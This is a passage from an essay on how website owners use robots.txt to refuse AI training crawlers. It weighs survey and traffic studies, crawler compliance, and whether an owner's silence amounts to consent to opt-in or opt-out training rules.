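Site owners refuse OpenAI much more often than they refuse Google. The second row of this table comes from Longpre and colleagues. The other rows give figures from the Reuters Institute, Originality.ai and BuzzStream, as Rijo reports them.

| Sites | Date | Refuse Google-Extended | Refuse OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-used news sites in ten countries | End of 2023 | 24% | 48% |
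| Largest sources in C4, by share of text | April 2024 | 9.8% | 25.9% |
| Top 1,000 websites | 2024 | 13.6% | 35.7% |
| 100 leading UK and US news sites | December 2025 | 46% | 62% |

Counts like this depend on which sites are included. A year later, Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, used a different list of the top 1,000 sites and found rules for GPTBot on only about 21% of them.

Google's argument from silence is strongest against publishers that refuse OpenAI by name but don't refuse Google-Extended. At the end of 2023, 97% of the news sites that refused Google also refused OpenAI, so about 23% of all the sites refused both companies and about 25% refused only OpenAI. Publishers in the second group knew how to refuse training, but some may not yet have responded to Google-Extended, which was only three months old. That explanation was weaker by December 2025, when at least 16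 of the 100 leading UK and US sites still refused GPTBot but not Google-Extended.

### What owners know and what they can change

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Nearly all of this group understood a short explanation of it, and 75% of those who understood said they were likely to use it. Over 97% of the artists surveyed wanted some way to block AI crawlers. Artists who fear AI were probably more willing to answer such a survey, so we can't generalize the results to all website owners.

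Of the 38 artists who had heard of robots.txt and ran their own sites, 27 had not used it, most often because they did not know how, and nine had no control over the file. The researchers also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites, most of them on one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. Squarespace had a button for refusing AI crawlers, and 17% of the artists there had used it.

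Google could argue that the gap between 97% and 17% suggests people object more readily in surveys than in practice. Liu and colleagues think artists did not know about the button or understand it, since Squarespace's explanation never mentioned robots.txt.

Lawenda's data support the second explanation, or at least show that a setting reveals little about what a site's owner wants. Shoptet, an e-commerce platform widely used in the Czech Republic and Slovakia, began refusing AI training by default in August or September 2026. By October, about 60% of its shops there carried the refusal. Without Shoptet's standard file, the Czech refusal rate would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Across the platforms Lawenda studied, 60% to 95% of sites refuse training when refusal is the default, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on. The rise in refusals came from Shoptet changing a setting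 that most shopkeepers then left alone, not from thousands of them turning against AI training in the same month. Other owners likewise leave alone a setting that allows training.

### Do crawlers obey?

Owners have less reason to write a refusal if they expect crawlers to ignore it, and most of the artists who were new to robots.txt expected that. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers comply by running four versions of the file on a busy university website for two weeks each. Under a total ban, GPTBot and ClaudeBot requested only robots.txt, while Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, kept fetching pages. Crawlers complied less as the rules got stricter, with an average compliance score of 0.62 for a request to slow down and 0.26 for the total ban.

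Liu and colleagues got similar results on two websites of their own. Seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, and Bytespider did not. But of 23 third-party tools that fetch pages for ChatGPT users, only one checked the file and obeyed it.

TollBit, which sells publishers a way to charge AI bots, reports that the share of AI bot requests bypassing robots.txt rose during 2025. It was 13.26% in the second quarter, according to TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025), and 30% in the fourth, according to Digiday. PPC Land (2026) reports TollBit's finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15% of the agents that fetch pages for AI tools in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. That figure excludes training crawlers.

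None of this tests Google's promise about Google-Extended, and Kim and colleagues exempted Googlebot from their bans.

### What refusing costs

Zhao and Berman studied whether publishers lose readers when they block AI crawlers. Of their 30 publishers, 24 blocked at least one AI crawler, mostly in the second half of 2023. They compared the change in each publisher's weekly visits after its first block with the change at publishers that had not blocked yet or never did. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes the influence of anything that affects all publishers at once, such as a busy news week. It assumes that the two groups' traffic would have moved in parallel without the blocks, as it roughly did in the 12 weeks before them.

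Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of the block, according to traffic estimates from the data firm SimilarWeb, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 13%. Estimates from a second data firm and a panel of human web users were similar but not statistically significant at the 5% level. After about 20 weeks the effect was no longer significant, and publishers outside the top 100 showed no loss.

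The study provides little evidence about refusing Google-Extended alone, because it dates each block from a publisher's first rule against any AI crawler, and publishers generally started with OpenAI's. For a publisher that refused OpenAI's GPTBot in August 2023, most of the six weeks had passed before Google-Extended existed.

It is also doubtful that refusing training caused the loss. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned the blocked publishers less often, so fewer people visited their sites. But refusing training affects only future models, and few of those would have reached the public within six weeks. Blocking crawlers that fetch pages for live answers could reduce traffic that quickly. A 2026 study by Yu-Kai Lin is consistent with this. According to the summary in Meng Liu's *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), news sites lost traffic rank when they blocked OpenAI's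 search crawler but not when they blocked its training crawler.

Meng Liu also studied whether sites left AI Overviews after Google opened the Search Console switch to everyone. Liu compared about 22,000 sites that block AI crawlers with 180,000 that block none, using archived results pages for 129,000 US searches. A site that used the switch would keep its rank but no longer appear among the sources in AI Overviews. Liu detected no mass departure in either group by mid-November. Even Penske and Chegg, which have appealed against the dismissal of their lawsuits, appeared in AI Overviews as often as before.

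Google can fairly cite this as evidence that most sites prefer being in AI Overviews to being left out. But a publisher that opts out while its competitors stay in loses clicks to them, so every newspaper could wish that AI Overviews did not exist and still have good reason to stay. The study also shows that owners treat AI Overviews and AI training differently, since thousands of sites that had refused Gemini training stayed in AI Overviews.

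### Four conditions of consent

Silence can be consent. If a club's chair proposes moving next week's meeting and asks for objections, the members who stay quiet have agreed. They heard the proposal, could easily have objected, had a right to decide, and knew the chair would take silence as agreement. In Field v. Google, the court asked what Google could reasonably infer from a site owner's conduct. Morally, it also matters whether the owner actually agreed, and the club example suggests these four conditions for actual agreement.

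Nobody asks website owners whether they object. A large publisher that has blocked GPTBot knows that companies train on web pages and has probably heard of Google-Extended. Evidence from artists and hosting platforms suggests that most small site owners don't know about either.

Not blocking Google-Extended comes closer to agreeing to AI training than allowing Googlebot does, but it doesn't show agreement to any specific use. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) argues that even an explicit choice about training is too broad, because the only options are missing out on AI or "consenting to all future uses of models in perpetuity". Requiring consent to each use may ask too much, since blood donors consent without choosing the patient. But a journalist might happily help to train a translation model and object to training one that writes the news, and no current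 control allows for that.

A choice can be free even if it has a downside. A restaurant that turns away large parties loses money, but nobody else imposed that loss. The situation is different when a powerful company imposes the loss on those who refuse. The UK's competition regulator did not consider blocking Googlebot a realistic option. A site that blocks Google-Extended loses only its place in Gemini's grounded answers, so publishers that don't care about those answers have a reasonably free choice about Gemini training.

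Whoever controls the server controls robots.txt, and that person often did not write the page. Longpre and colleagues estimate that sites that mainly host their users' content supplied between 28% and 40% of the text in the three datasets, though with wide margins of error. Suppose someone has posted bird photographs on a forum for twenty years. The forum's operator decides whether to refuse training and may sell access to the photographs, as Reddit has done with its users' posts. The photographer may have granted the forum a broad licence on joining, which could settle the legal question. But that licence is weak evidence that the photographer agreed to AI training, because hardly anyone joining a forum twenty years ago had it in mind.

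A scientist may want AI models to learn from an article even though the journal's publisher has closed it to them. An illustrator who refuses training on a personal site has no say over whether the magazine that published the same drawing allows it.

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its customers "delegated consent". People sensibly delegate many decisions, including most of their computer's security settings. But customers can only delegate a decision they know about, and Shoptet introduced its default after many of its shops had already joined.

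A well-informed publisher's silence about Google-Extended may therefore be real but limited consent to Gemini training on articles the publisher owns. For most other websites, at least one condition for consent is not met, usually the owner's knowledge.

### The case for using pages without asking

AI companies can accept all this and still argue that they don't need consent, because people do many harmless things with other people's published work without asking.

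Anyone who puts a page on the open web without a password invites strangers to read it and learn from it. A student may read a thousand newspaper articles to learn how to write one and owes the newspapers nothing. Linguists count words in web pages, and nobody thinks the authors should be able to stop them. A model mostly learns facts, grammar and the general structure of a news story, which belong to everybody.

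Training a model on an article also leaves the article on the site, where readers can still find it. One article's effect on a model trained on trillions of words is usually too small to measure.

Asking every site owner for permission would be impractical. More than 10 million domains appear in all three datasets that Longpre and colleagues studied. Many of their owners have died, moved on or left no address, and the owner of a site often can't speak for its authors. If companies had to wait for permission, they would also lose the text of everyone who didn't mind but never replied. Lawenda found that owners rarely change a setting, so either default, "yes" or "no", would misrepresent the owners who disagree with it.

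The benefits of AI training go far beyond the companies. More than a billion people use AI, including many of the website owners whose text trained it. Models trained on a narrower web would know less about small places and small languages. Lawenda notes that a few platforms' defaults already affect how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text is available for training. A narrower web would also hurt researchers. Longpre and colleagues point out that more than 10,000 research articles reportedly cite Common Crawl, and that sites now block it to keep AI companies out.

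### Context, pay and substitution

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, publishing a page does not open it to every use. She argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, which govern who receives it and on what terms. Moving the information to another setting can wrong them even if it was never secret. For example, a mother who describes her child's death in an open online support group is writing for other bereaved parents. A company that trains a commercial chatbot on her post changes both the audience and the purpose.

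Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, so it applies much better to that post than to a newspaper's flood report. She accepts that a new practice can be justified if it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting better than the old one. Search engines arguably met that standard by bringing readers to the pages they copied. Training doesn't bring readers to those pages, so it needs some other justification.

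The American privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue in *The Great Scrape* that companies wrongly treat publicly available personal data as free for the taking. They say mass scraping conflicts with nearly every basic principle of privacy law, including consent and limits on using data for new purposes, but acknowledge that scraping also makes web search, archives and valuable research possible. An AI company could reply that it wants the language in a post and has no interest in its author, but this reply is less convincing because models sometimes memorise text from their training data.

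The comparison with a student fails once the model's output starts to replace the page. Two randomised experiments that Meng Liu cites found that AI Overviews cut clicks to websites by about 40% on the searches where they appear. That harm comes from AI answers, which may depend little on training. Another study Liu cites is more relevant to training. It found that after a stock-image marketplace admitted AI-generated pictures, sales of other pictures fell by 28%. Photographers who lost those sales kept their photographs but earned less from them.

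Defenders of reuse can answer that new technology has always taken customers from somebody, and that the losers don't usually get a veto. This is a good answer to site owners who want control, but a weaker one to those who want money. AI companies already pay some large publishers, but a single blog's share would be tiny, and calculating it might cost more than the payment. A fund for writers and artists, financed by a levy on AI companies, would avoid that problem and would not require anyone's consent.

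### Opt-in or opt-out

If some owners object and companies can't ask everyone, someone has to be responsible for raising the question of consent. *Yes, But Not Always* argues that AI companies should be responsible, because rights holders can't find every copy of their work or refuse every AI system, and refusing has no effect once a model has trained on the work.

The last point is the most persuasive. A company that trains on a page whose owner objects can't easily undo the mistake, whereas a company that leaves out a page whose owner would have agreed loses only that page and can include it next time. For a single page, it is therefore safer to ask first. But a company that did this across the whole web would have to leave out nearly everything, because hardly any owners would answer.

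An opt-out rule can be a fair compromise for business and news websites if owners hear about it, refusing takes one simple step, and companies don't penalize owners who refuse. It would still mean using pages without consent, because most owners would say nothing, and silence is not agreement. For personal writing, such as a post in a support group, an opt-in rule is easier to defend because the author has more at stake and is less likely to be watching for changes in robots.txt.

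Asking owners may also be more practical than AI companies suggest, because a few platforms serve a large share of websites. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers. Lawenda observes that a question at sign-up records an explicit decision, unlike a default or a hidden switch. If all the large hosting services asked this question, millions of owners would answer it within a few years. The teacher with the bird photographs would still depend on the forum to pass the question on.
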